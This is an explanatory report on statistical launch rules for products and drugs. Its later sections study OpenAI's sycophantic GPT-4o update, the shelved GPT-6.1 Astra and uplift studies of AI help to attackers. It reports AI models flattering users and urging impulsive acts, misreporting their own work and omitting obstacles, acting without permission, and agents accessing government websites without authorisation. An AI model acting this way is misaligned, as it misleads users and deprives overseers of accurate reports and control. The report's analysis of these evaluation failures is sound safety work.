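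The last two columns of the table use a sceptical prior, equivalent to the company having already seen 98 harms in tests of similar features, split evenly between treatment and control.

| True effect on the rate of harm | Uniform prior: before | After | Sceptical prior: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 50% | 79% | 50% | 61% |
| An increase of half or more | 40% | 51% | 2% | 3% |
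| At least a doubling | 33% | 31% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With the uniform prior, there is a 79% probability that the feature raised the rate of harm, despite the p-value of 0.58. But much of that probability came from the prior. Before any data, the uniform prior gives a new feature a one-in-three chance of at least doubling the harm, which few developers would believe, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The data made a doubling slightly less likely.

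If an increase of half or more would cost the company 50B, it should hold the feature back under either prior, because 51% and 3% are both above the 2% limit. If the cost is 20B, the limit is 4.8% and the two priors lead to opposite decisions, and 13 harms are too few to settle the disagreement.

### Error rates that depend on the disease

The most detailed proposal of this kind is for drug approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the usual 2.5% threshold with the one that would minimise the expected harm to patients. In their model, a drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and each possibility has a prior probability of 50%. They counted four losses:

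- If the FDA approves an ineffective drug, future patients suffer its side effects.
- If the FDA rejects an effective drug, future patients go on suffering from the disease.
- If the drug is ineffective, the trial participants who take it suffer the side effects too.
- If the drug is effective, each extra participant delays it for everybody else.

They measured losses on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using data on the burden of disease in the US in 2010. A disease's severity is the number of deaths plus the years people lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same formula gave 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, and they used that value for every drug. They then searched for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected loss.

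The fourth column of the table shows the result of applying the B/(B + L) rule to their figures, where B is the severity of the disease and L is 0.07.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Approve if the probability that the drug doesn't work is below | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 88% | 16.6% |
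| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 79% | 8.1% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 75% | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 59% | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 42% | 1.2% |

For a pancreatic cancer patient, missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, so approving a drug makes sense if the chance that it works is above 9%. Even with this low threshold, only 28% of ineffective drugs are approved, because the trial is large enough that its results are usually clear.

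The conventional 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too lenient for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. A standard trial with 90% power would be best only for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affected about 17,500 people. In the version published four years later under the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

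These results are sensitive to the prior. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that if pancreatic cancer drugs had a 60% chance of working, the best error rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. With a prior of 20% and the same trial size, their formula gives about 14%. The rate drops to the conventional 2.5% only when about 1 drug in 50 works. The conclusion that 2.5% is too strict for this disease still holds for most plausible priors.

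The model uses a single figure for side effects, even though cancer drugs are often more toxic than other medicines. But with a 50% prior, side effects would have to be about 3.3 times as bad as death to justify the conventional 2.5% threshold. A defender of that threshold has to appeal to losses outside the model, such as the money patients spend on useless drugs or the better treatment they give up.

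The model also leaves out drugs that work but cause a serious harm, which was the worry about rosiglitazone. It sets the standard of proof for a benefit and assumes an average level of harm. To set a margin for heart attacks this way, a regulator would have to estimate how many extra heart attacks the drug's benefits would outweigh, which the FDA's 2008 guidance did not do.

The FDA has moved a little way towards this approach, though it has not adopted a threshold that varies with the severity of the disease. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a company may, in specific contexts and with the agency's agreement, design a trial without fixing its type I error rate. The company has to justify the design with Bayesian measures and show how it performs in a wide range of scenarios.

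### Deciding without a prior

Some statisticians reject priors because they find them subjective or because nobody has relevant experience. They can still take losses into account by using regret, which is how much worse a decision's outcome is than that of the best decision possible with full knowledge. If a new product would make people worse off by 3 units, and a decision rule has a 20% chance of launching it, the rule's expected regret is 0.6 units. The minimax regret rule is the one with the smallest maximum expected regret across all the effects the product might have.

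Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, notes that a rule that minimises the worst loss never approves anything new, because the worst case is always that the innovation is harmful. That makes it useless for setting a launch threshold. Minimax regret, which minimises the worst regret, also counts the benefits that people miss when a good innovation is rejected. If regret from launching a harmful innovation and regret from rejecting a good one matter equally, the rule is to adopt whichever option did better in the test, however small the difference.

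Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, extended this to planners who consider one mistake worse than the other. The planner multiplies the regret from adopting an inferior product by a factor K and chooses the rule that minimizes the larger of the two worst-case regrets. The larger K is, the further above zero the estimate must be before the planner adopts the product. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, gives the formulas and the values of K at which the conventional tests would be optimal, which are about 102 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and about 970 for one at the 1% level.

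Textbooks sometimes give a much lower figure, 19 to 1, because the 5% test is the minimax rule if every mistaken adoption loses 19 points and every mistaken rejection loses 1. Tetenov points out that this treats tiny errors and huge ones as equally bad. With regret, a mistake counts for more when the product's true effect is larger. A 5% test almost never adopts a product that does great harm, but it often rejects one with a substantial benefit, so only a planner with a very strong aversion to mistaken adoption would choose it.

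Many companies act as if withholding a good product were worse than launching a harmful one, which is the wrong way round. If the harm metric captures everything that matters about a change, a company that uses an inferiority test at the 5% level is treating the first error as 102 times as bad as the second.

Most products also have benefits that the harm metric doesn't capture. Suppose those benefits would justify an increase in harm of up to M. For K = 50, the minimax regret rule is then to launch only if the estimated increase is at least 1.41 standard errors below M. This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of M and a one-sided error rate of about 8%. The margin depends only on how much harm the benefits justify, and the error rate depends only on K, which is how much worse it is to exceed that amount of harm than to miss out on the benefits.

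In the crash example from the discussion of Spotify, the estimate was 0.7 standard errors below the margin, so the minimax regret rule is to launch only if K is below about 7.

The worst case in minimax regret may be something nobody considers likely, an objection that Opocher notes critics often raise. If a company has results from thousands of similar features and most of them did no harm, it would be ignoring good evidence by giving those results no weight.

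### Expected loss in A/B tests

Decision-theoretic methods for A/B tests often require less data than significance tests. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) studied marketers who test two versions of an advertisement or website and then show the better performer to everyone else. A longer test exposes more customers to the worse version but reduces the chance of choosing it for the rest. In all three of their applications, the most profitable test size was substantially smaller than the usual recommendation. If two advertisements perform almost equally well, choosing the wrong one costs very little, so proving which is better isn't worth the expense.

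This reasoning works poorly for a rare and serious harm. A test sized for profit will often be too small to provide any information about wiped files, and choosing the wrong version is then a serious mistake. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that the best size also depends on where the gains come from. If most come from typical improvements, a company should run a few large tests. If most come from rare, huge successes, it should try many ideas in small tests, because a huge success is easy to see. Small tests would also reveal a harm that affects a large share of users, but they would usually miss one that affects 1 user in 10,000.

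Some companies now base their decisions directly on expected loss. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a rule from the testing company VWO that stops a test once the expected loss from choosing the better-looking version falls below a set tolerance. The paper describes limiting expected loss as a natural aim when a company has already paid for development and the only remaining risk is releasing a harmful version.

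*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) proposes a launch rule for supply-chain experiments at Amazon, where a policy may raise revenue but also require more investment. The experiment's owners state how much of one metric they would trade for another. The software uses those rates to add up the expected effects, and recommends launching if the expected loss is lower than that of not launching. A team can treat a metric as a guardrail by giving it a very large weight.

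The losses in the paper's example are proportional to the effects, so the recommendation depends only on each metric's average estimate after it is combined with the prior. Two policies with the same averages get the same recommendation, even if one could plausibly be disastrous. A large enough gain in revenue can also outweigh any amount of damage. For these reasons, the rule is not a guardrail in the usual sense. The method allows other loss functions, and a company worried about severe harm would need one in which the loss grows faster than the harm.

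Alcain and colleagues at Meta take a different approach. They count only the harmful side of the range of possible effects, and multiply the probability of harm by its average size if it occurs. For an estimated increase in harm d with a standard error SE, and no prior information about its size,

expected harm = d × Φ(d/SE) + SE × φ(d/SE)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a value and Φ, as before, is the share below it. A launch with an expected harm above one threshold is blocked automatically, and human reviewers examine those between that threshold and a lower one.

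In the crash example, there is a 76% chance that crashes rose, and the expected harm is 0.12 percentage points, or 12,000 people among 10 million users. If the test had only 50 users per arm and one crash in each, the expected harm would be roughly 1.1 points, about nine times as much. Unlike the interval rule the paper criticises, a limit on expected harm gets harder to pass with less data.

There is little evidence that an expected-loss threshold works in practice. Alcain and colleagues compared it with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, three of which the committee had blocked. A threshold of 1% expected loss reproduced all 17 decisions, but they had chosen the threshold to fit those decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn and predicted the committee's decision from the rest, they got all 14 launches and two of the three blocks right. A simpler rule,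 blocking any launch with more than an 80% probability of harm, did equally well. The comparison also shows only that a formula can match the committee's decisions, which may have been wrong.

Under the B/(B + L) rule, the 80% figure implies that a harmful launch is only a quarter as bad as withholding a safe one. That may be reasonable for a slight dip in a usage metric, but it would be a strange standard for injuries.

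### When weak evidence is enough

Under the threshold formula, a company should sometimes launch on weak evidence, or even when harm is more likely than not. If a redesigned menu might irritate users for a week until the company changes it back, L may be half of B, which puts the limit at 67%. With the counts of 5 and 8 and a uniform prior, the probability that the redesign raised complaints by half or more would be 51%, which is below the limit, so the company should still launch.

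A company can also reduce the damage from a serious harm by launching in stages. Suppose L is 50B for the file-storage app, which has 50 million users. The company first releases the feature to 1 million of them and compares them with 1 million who keep the old version. If the feature doubles the error rate, it will wipe the files of about 100 extra people, instead of 5,000 in a full launch, and the test will almost certainly detect the increase, with about 200 cases against 100.

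Staging the rollout reduces the loss from a harmful feature to a fiftieth of L, which equals B. Leaving aside the delay and the small chance of a false alarm, a staged rollout is better than withholding the feature whenever the probability of harm is below 50%, compared with 2% for a full launch. After the weak test that left an 8% chance of harm, the company should therefore start a staged rollout rather than launch to everyone or give up on the feature.

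A company can often reverse a launch but not the harm it has already done. The 100 people who lost their files, for example, don't get them back. Staging the launch reduces the number of people at risk while the company learns, but it doesn't undo the harm to those already affected.

The benefit of staging also depends on detecting the harm before the next stage. If users don't notice missing files for months, a harmful feature may appear safe in the first stage. Suppose the first stage detects the harm only half the time and the company otherwise launches to everyone. The expected loss from a harmful feature is then 51% of L, and the limit on the probability of harm falls from 50% to 3.8%. Staging provides little protection against harms that appear slowly, are too rare to show up among the first users, or continue after the company withdraws the product.

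Manski, in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, considers a similar problem in medicine, where doctors must treat a new group of patients each period while evidence about a new treatment accumulates. Drug trials tend to be short, so researchers often judge a drug by early signs instead of waiting for the outcomes that matter to patients. The FDA's two-stage margin for heart risk partly remedied this.

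Collecting more data takes money and time, so a company also needs to know when to stop. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) adds a third option to adopting or rejecting a policy, which is to collect more evidence. It uses minimax regret to calculate an "A-value", the highest price at which another study would be worth running. The calculation requires only the estimate, its standard error and an assumption about how precise the next study would be. Weaker evidence raises the A-value. For the same p-value, a more precise first study lowers the A-value, because the effects still in doubt are smaller.

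They applied this to 42 evaluations of programmes that give people cash, assuming a $10 million rollout of each. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value of further research. A $500,000 follow-up study was worthwhile for only three of them.

The A-value should be applied carefully in a staged rollout. Epanomeritakis and Viviano assume that the cost of the next study doesn't depend on the policy's true effect. This is reasonable for researchers' salaries, but the main cost of a staged rollout may be harm to the first users, which does depend on that effect.

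### Who chooses the numbers

Using a formula for the threshold shifts the argument to the values of L, B and the prior. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reviews ways to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. The ideas are over 60 years old, but drug developers hardly used them until recently. One of the paper's referees raised the obvious difficulty of how to set the weights. The paper mentions a comparison with a criminal trial, where the right balance depends on whether a guilty person faces execution or a fine.

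Whoever sets the losses can usually get the decision they want without making an arithmetic error. At a company, the benefits of a launch mostly go to the company, while much of the harm falls on users or on people who never chose the product. Suppose the full cost of a harmful launch is 50B but the company bears only a tenth of it. If the company uses 5B in its own calculation, it leaves out the cost to everyone else, and the limit on the probability of harm rises from 2% to 17%.

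Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives, possibly joined by carers, doctors, drug companies and policy makers, should estimate the costs of each error for the FDA. The board would only advise, to make it harder for any one group to manipulate the result. Alcain and colleagues would have a central board set the thresholds for a whole company. Either arrangement is better than letting a product team choose L for its own launch, though a company's board still answers to the company. Patients also disagree. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may accept a risk that a patient with a slow-growing tumour would refuse, and an average of their views may suit neither.

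The prior is just as easy to manipulate. With L = 50B and a 10% prior, the file-storage company needs a test with 83% power. A 20% prior would raise the required power to 92%, but if the team argues the prior down to 1.9%, it can launch without testing. Unlike a margin, a low prior can pass for a technical assumption, so reviewers may not realise that it determined the launch decision.

The best defence is to calculate the prior from past experiments, as Ng and Imbens do, but their method still requires choosing how strongly past results pull the new estimate towards the average. At the strongest setting, which they reject as unreasonable, the method shrank almost every effect close to zero. Past experiments may also have been too small to detect a rare harm.

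Changing the threshold can also make an accurate prior out of date. A company that pays C for a trial and earns R from an approval can expect to profit from testing a useless drug if the drug's chance of passing is greater than C/R. Tetenov estimates C/R at 14.9% for an average drug ($119 million in final-stage trial costs against $802 million in profits) and 2.7% for a drug in the top tenth by sales. A strict threshold discourages companies from testing drugs they expect to fail. Regulators don't see those drugs, so the record of past trials overstates how promising new drugs would be under a looser threshold.

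*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends an error rate of about a quarter of C/R to keep the share of ineffective drugs among those approved below 25%. For Tetenov's average drug, that rate would be about 3.7%, far below the 27.9% that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for pancreatic cancer. A drug for a rare cancer may earn much less than average, which would raise C/R. Still, an error rate of 27.9% could attract enough ineffective drugs to make the 50% prior used to calculate it much too optimistic.

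In software, C is often close to zero, so no practical error rate would discourage a team from testing a bad idea, or from testing it repeatedly. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a feature, each doing harm equal to the margin. If each version gets a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Alcain and colleagues call this the "Safe" Winner's Curse. A review board can greatly reduce the problem by requiring a fresh test of any version that passes after others have failed, since a version this harmful has only a 5% chance of passing again.

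## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A launch rule can only account for harms that someone measures. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the default AI model in its chatbot ChatGPT, without measuring the harm that mattered most. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

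### How OpenAI decided to launch

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's review of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks a new version then had to go through.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
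|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Staff talking to the model at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
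| Sycophancy test | Did not exist | None |

The safety result in the table comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

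OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a version with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the version because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision the company described in its review as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. People immediately complained publicly about the model's absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

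### When the harm improves the metrics

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But none of the launch tests checked for it. OpenAI did test for some other misbehaviour, such as deception and hallucination (making things up), but mainly to track progress rather than to block launches.

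Nobody had measured sycophancy, and the good scores for maths, coding and misuse gave no evidence about whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI treated the lack of bad results as a sign of safety.

The favorable A/B result should have made the company slightly more worried about sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a sycophantic update has an 80% chance of beating the old version with users, and a non-sycophantic update has a 50% chance. A win then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.6, which raises a 10% probability to about 15%. These percentages are invented, but the probability rises whenever sycophancy makes a win more likely.

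A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely and made the case for launching look even stronger. The guardrails at Airbnb and Spotify work because a harmful change makes some metric worse, but here the harm probably improved the success metrics.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on these ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better.

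Ratings also capture only a user's reaction to one response. In its first statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may enjoy a compliment and only realise after a week that the chatbot praises everything.

### Why a distress metric might have missed it

One remedy is to add a harm metric to the A/B test, such as the share of users who show signs of serious distress, but these signs are rare. OpenAI published its first estimates six months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

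OpenAI has said only that the A/B test involved a "small number" of users. As a hypothetical, suppose there were 50,000 in each arm, the test ran for a week, and the update raised a 0.15% signal by 20%. The control arm would have 75 cases on average and the treatment arm 90. The standard error of the difference is √(75 + 90), or about 12.8 cases, so the power is

Φ(15/12.8 − 1.96) ≈ 21%

The test would miss a 20% increase about four times out of five. If OpenAI had considered a 20% rise and no rise equally likely before the test, a non-significant result would have lowered the probability of a rise only from 50% to 45%. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a 20% rise would have meant about 150,000 more people a week showing the signal.

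The table shows the same calculation for a rarer signal and for one with many false alarms, both with a 20% rise in real cases.

| Signal | Power with 50,000 users per arm | Users per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | 21% | 287,000 |
| 0.07% of weekly users | 12% | 617,000 |
| 0.15%, but half are false alarms | 9% | 1.1 million |

The update would not increase false positives, so they would dilute any measured rise in distress. If half of the flagged users are not really in distress, a 20% rise in real cases appears as only a 10% rise in flagged users. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system produces false positives, since a stricter system would miss too many real cases, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

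OpenAI has enough users to run a test of the right size, since 287,000 people per arm is only about 0.06% of its weekly users. But the test would expose people to the harm in order to detect it. About 86 more people in the treatment arm would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or whichever signal the test tracked, before anyone could be reasonably sure that the update was responsible. A one-week test might also end before the harm appears, particularly if people come to depend on the chatbot gradually.

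Scoring the model's responses requires far less data, because sycophancy is much more common than its worst consequences and testers can provoke it deliberately. OpenAI now scores responses in sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. In October 2025 its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard in 97% of the conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. With 1,000 independent conversations per model, such a test would have about 90% power to detect a fall from 97% to 94%, a doubling of the failure rate.

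The scores don't translate into a number of people harmed, because OpenAI chooses test conversations that are likely to go wrong, and failure rates in them are much higher than in ordinary use. To block a launch based on the scores, OpenAI also has to decide how large a drop it will tolerate. Still, a direct test of the responses would have had a good chance of catching HH, while a count of users in distress probably would have missed it.

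### How much the testers' unease was worth

OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. Their unease was evidence of a problem with the update, and its strength depends on how often they feel uneasy about bad updates compared with good ones.

Suppose testers complain about 60% of updates with a serious behaviour problem and 20% of updates without one. A complaint then triples the odds of a problem, raising a 10% probability to 25%. OpenAI should then launch only if releasing a bad update is less than three times as bad as holding back a good one. If testers instead complain about half of good updates, a complaint raises the probability only to 12%, and the company should launch unless releasing a bad update is at least 7.5 times as bad as holding back a good one.

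OpenAI has not published these rates and may not know them. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is far too few to measure them. Even if testers had raised no complaints about five good updates, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, the company had a specific warning from its own experts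 about a problem it had not tested for.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a short commentary on the review, the software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks. That assumes the two conflicted. The tests had shown that users liked the model and that it was good at maths and coding, which could also be true of a sycophantic model.

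### The case against letting impressions veto data

If testers could veto a launch whenever one of them felt uneasy, a company would hold back many good updates. The AI researcher Lambert (2025) writes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that strange models are common and that it is often hard to work out what is wrong with them. OpenAI probably had hundreds of measurements in favour of the update. Lambert also asks whether HH might have been a much better assistant for most purposes and bad only at personal reflection and debate.

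Testers may just be reporting their own taste. An expert who helped design the old personality may dislike a new one because it is different. Even professionals differ in such judgements. According to OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A veto based on impressions is also easy to abuse because nobody can check the impressions, whereas a test with a fixed threshold at least has known error rates. A manager who opposes a launch for other reasons can say that the model feels wrong, and one who wants to launch can look for a tester who likes the model.

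Hindsight makes the testers look more reliable than the evidence supports, because people remember this launch, where the testers were right, and never hear about updates that testers disliked but that turned out well. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. Nobody can know whether they are usually right without counting both the cases where they were right and the cases where they were wrong.

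These are good objections to letting an impression block a launch indefinitely, but OpenAI could have paused long enough to test the testers' concerns. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists public datasets that OpenAI could have used. If the testers were wrong, the pause would have delayed the launch by perhaps a week or two, so even weak evidence was enough to justify it.

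OpenAI had recently dismissed another warning as weak. Its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later. The criticism was partly fair, since unhappy people may use chatbots more to begin with. But adding a reminder to take a break is a small change, so it needed much less evidence than a claim that ChatGPT causes harm.

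### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like ...". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let some volunteers try certain models early.

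OpenAI promised to measure more kinds of misbehaviour and to treat the results as grounds for stopping a launch. It also promised to stop a launch when the measurements look good but the testers are worried, which was the situation that April.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI began measuring more. In August 2025 it listed reduced sycophancy among the advances in GPT-5's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. That October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

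Outsiders have found it hard to check how OpenAI uses the results. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had approved the April update and what score a model needed for launch.

In August 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and announced that "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The company had tested for sycophancy this time, but the announcement did not give the size of the tests or the largest rise they could have missed, so readers could not judge how strong the evidence was.

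Comparing an update with the previous version also does not show whether the previous version was acceptable. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A later update could have shown no rise in sycophancy compared with GG and still flattered people far too much.

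The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so the cases can't be blamed on it, but they suggest that OpenAI was quicker to fix the version that had embarrassed it than the underlying problem.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, describes the model as more capable than earlier ones of finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done,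 and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Jain said in a fuller statement, quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but this time bad results on such tests helped to stop a major launch, even though the model performed its tasks better. This is good evidence that the company kept the first promise.

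It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI kept the second promise. Zeff writes that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, so their judgement may have played a part, but the model also did badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. OpenAI therefore didn't have to choose between good test results and experts' concerns. To show that it had kept this harder promise, OpenAI would have to hold back a model because the people who used it were worried, even though it had passed its tests. Outsiders might never hear of such a decision, so the lack of a public example doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise.

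The company was also under far more pressure than in 2025. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A rule that stops a launch in these circumstances may not stop one when there is no outside scrutiny and a competitor is ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be making it.

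OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. The fault may have been much milder this time, and a small worsening may be acceptable in exchange for a more useful model. But Jain's explanation in September did not specify how much worsening was too much, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI had relaxed it.

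## Studies that found no significant help to would-be attackers

OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o's responses for sycophancy directly. It is much harder to test whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon, because researchers can't let volunteers try to build one. They instead set people a safer task that calls for similar knowledge or skills. Some participants can use an AI model and the internet, and others can use only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups estimates how much the model helps, which AI safety researchers call uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

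In an uplift study, a higher score for the group with the AI model counts as harm. Researchers have mostly tested for this harm with inferiority tests, so they flag it only when the difference is significant. Several AI companies have reported non-significant results, and at least one used such a result to justify a release.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a study of 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the others had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. It gave everyone the same five written research tasks, and experts who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

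The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. For the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of the four differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

"At most" implies an upper limit, but OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these differences. It reports in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. If this refers to the biologists, the standard error was no more than about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval could then have run from 0.2 points lower with GPT-4 to 1.9 points higher. Whether 1.9 points out of 10 is still mild depends on how much danger an extra point represents, which OpenAI acknowledged it didn't know.

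GPT-4 had been on the market since 2023, so this study was a trial of a method, not a test of whether to launch the model. But others treated the result as a finding that the model was safe. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. The word "also" refers to an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, which compared 15 teams and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans (p = 0.64).

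### What the correction does

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which Spotify also applies to its success metrics. With ten outcomes, each needs a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, to count as significant. If the outcomes are independent and there is no real effect, the correction cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from about 40% to about 5%.

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the model's true effect on one outcome is large enough for an uncorrected two-sided test to have 80% power. The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80 standard errors. At a threshold of 0.005, the observed difference has to exceed 2.81 standard errors, so power falls to

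Φ(2.80 − 2.81) ≈ 50%

The table shows the same effect with other numbers of outcomes. The last column gives the probability that the effect is real after a non-significant result on that outcome, if the probability was 50% beforehand.

| Outcomes tested | Threshold for each | Power | Sample needed to restore 80% power | Probability of harm after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | – | 17% |
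| 5 | 0.01 | 59% | 1.5 times as large | 29% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 50% | 1.7 times as large | 34% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 31% | 2.2 times as large | 41% |

OpenAI tested every measure on every task separately for each group. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, that could have meant up to 50 tests, but the text does not specify how many the correction covered.

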